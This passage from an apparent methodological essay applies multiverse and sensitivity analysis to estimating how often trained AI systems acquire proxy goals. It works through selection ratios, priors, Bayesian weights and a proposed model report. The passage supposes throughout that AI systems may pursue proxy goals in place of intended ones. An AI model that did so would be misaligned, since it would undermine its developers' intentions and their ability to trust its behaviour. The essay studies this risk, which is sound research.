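The remaining 12% or so comes from interactions. One of these explains why the number of outcome kinds ranks fourth when varied alone but second in the full grid. The baseline treats the nine cases as strong evidence, so the prior has little effect, and adding a third kind lowers the answer only from 0.91 to 0.83. When selection or low relevance weakens the evidence, the same change can lower the answer from 0.50 to 0.33.

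The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors matters less than selection and relevance, but those two priors have the same mean and differ only in how concentrated they are around it. A prior with a different mean can have a larger effect. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks the selection ratio is very large should stay at 10%, far below any value in the grid.

The ranking also depends on which options the analyst lists. Without the very large selection ratio, relevance comes first with a gap of 22 points, followed by selection with 15, the number of kinds with 14, the effective number of cases with 10 and the starting prior with 7. An analyst should therefore publish the options along with the ranking. The choice between standard priors, which statisticians debate most, has the least effect in both rankings.

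### Why 0.33 to 0.95 is not a probability interval

It is safer to treat every answer from a justified specification as possible than to treat the 72 answers as a sample and conclude that the true value probably lies near the middle. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against that inference as an "illusion of probability". An answer that appears often in a multiverse isn't more likely to be right, since the specifications may not be equally plausible and many of them depend on one another.

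For example, a third of the grid's entries are either 0.50 or 0.33, only because the other choices make no difference once the selection ratio is very large. If an analyst keeps one copy of each of these two results and deletes the 22 duplicates, the grid's average rises from 0.57 to 0.63 without any new evidence about AI systems.

To get a probability interval, the analyst has to give each specification a weight, namely the probability that its assumptions are the right ones. The weights must take the nine cases into account. Suppose that someone accepts the baseline except for the selection ratio, and at first thinks that ratios of 1, 10 and "very large" are equally likely. With a uniform prior on θ, the chance that all nine published cases show a proxy is 10% if r is 1, about 44% if r is 10, and nearly 100% if r is very large. By Bayes' theorem, the weights change from a third each to

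$$\frac{0.10}{1.535}\approx 7\%,\qquad \frac{0.435}{1.535}\approx 28\%,\qquad \frac{1}{1.535}\approx 65\%.$$

A record with no successes is therefore a reason to suspect strong selection. This shift in the weights depends on the uniform prior. Someone already sure that nearly all setups produce proxies would have no such reason. The weighted probability of a proxy goal is 0.07 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.65 × 0.50, or about 0.59, compared with 0.71 under the original equal weights.

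The interval needs more than these three averages, because each specification also leaves some uncertainty about the proxy rate. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) treats a multiverse as a collection of probability distributions, one for each specification, instead of a collection of single numbers. For the nine cases, the analyst would mix the posterior distributions of θ in proportion to their weights:

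$$p(\theta\mid\text{cases})=\sum_c w_c\,p_c(\theta\mid\text{cases}).$$

With the weights above, the mixture gives a 95% probability interval of about 0.04 to 0.99 for the average rate across setups. This interval is wider than the range of the grid, even though it allows for doubt about only one of the five choices. People who disagree about the weights can calculate their own intervals from the same grid.

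### Twenty more anecdotes or twenty sampled setups

A sensitivity analysis can identify which assumption most deserves further research, a use Saltelli and colleagues call *factor prioritisation*. Here the selection ratio is the best candidate. Researchers could try to estimate it by asking laboratories about unpublished experiments, or collect data it doesn't apply to.

Suppose researchers can collect one of two kinds of new evidence. They can gather 20 more published cases of proxy goals in the same way as the first nine, or they can choose 20 training setups at random before anyone knows the outcomes and train one system in each. Suppose 12 of these 20 systems have a proxy goal. The table uses a uniform prior and two kinds of outcome, and gives every case full weight.

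| Evidence | r = 1 | r = 10 | r very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine cases | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| The nine cases and twenty more published proxies | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| The nine cases and twenty sampled setups, 12 with proxies | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The extra anecdotes widen the disagreement from 41 points to 47, because someone who assumes no selection becomes nearly certain of a proxy goal, while someone who assumes very strong selection doesn't change their estimate. With the sampled setups, the gap shrinks to 12 points, because the selection ratio now affects only the nine old cases. Adding the sampled setups to all 72 specifications narrows the full range from 0.33–0.95 to 0.57–0.72. The new setups must be similar to those the developer cares about, or analysts will again disagree about relevance.

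The improvement depends partly on the sample's result. If only 2 of the 20 sampled systems had a proxy goal, the estimates in the last row would range from 0.39 with no selection to 0.14 with very strong selection. This 25-point gap would reflect the conflict between the old record and the new sample. But such a low rate would also make "no selection" hard to believe, so the 0.39 estimate would deserve little weight.

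Twenty sampled setups give a useful but rough estimate of the average rate. With 12 proxies among the 20 and the old cases left out, a 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.78. Twenty anecdotes can't provide such an interval unless r is already known.

The rate in one new setup is harder to estimate. Researchers can't tell how much setups differ from one outcome per setup, whether those outcomes come from anecdotes or a random sample. They would have to train several systems in each sampled setup, perhaps 200 in total instead of 20. If chance error within each setup were small, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread τ would then run from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the observed spread.

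Even the larger experiment would leave a wide range of possible rates for a new setup. If the average rate is 0.5 and the observed spread is 1 on the log-odds scale, the standard prediction interval with twenty setups is 0.10 to 0.90. Unlimited data would narrow it only to 0.12 to 0.88. Beyond twenty setups, a developer would learn more about their own system by training and testing a few copies in the new setup than by adding to the general record.

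### A model report

An analyst could publish a main estimate that uses a uniform prior, two kinds of outcome, a selection ratio of 10, and three effective cases at half weight.

- Probability that the next system has a proxy goal: 0.58, with answers from 0.33 to 0.95 across 72 sets of assumptions.
- 95% interval for the proxy rate in a new setup: 0.10 to 0.98 if all setups share one rate. It may cover almost the whole scale if they differ, and the cases don't show how much they do.
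- Effective sample size: 1.5 cases.
- Choices that matter most: the selection ratio, the number of outcome kinds and the relevance of old cases to new systems. A starting probability far from one half would matter as much.
- What would change the estimate: twenty relevant setups, chosen before their outcomes are known. Two proxies among them would lower the probability to below 0.2, and eighteen would raise it to about 0.86.
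- What would hardly help: more published failures without a count of the attempts behind them.
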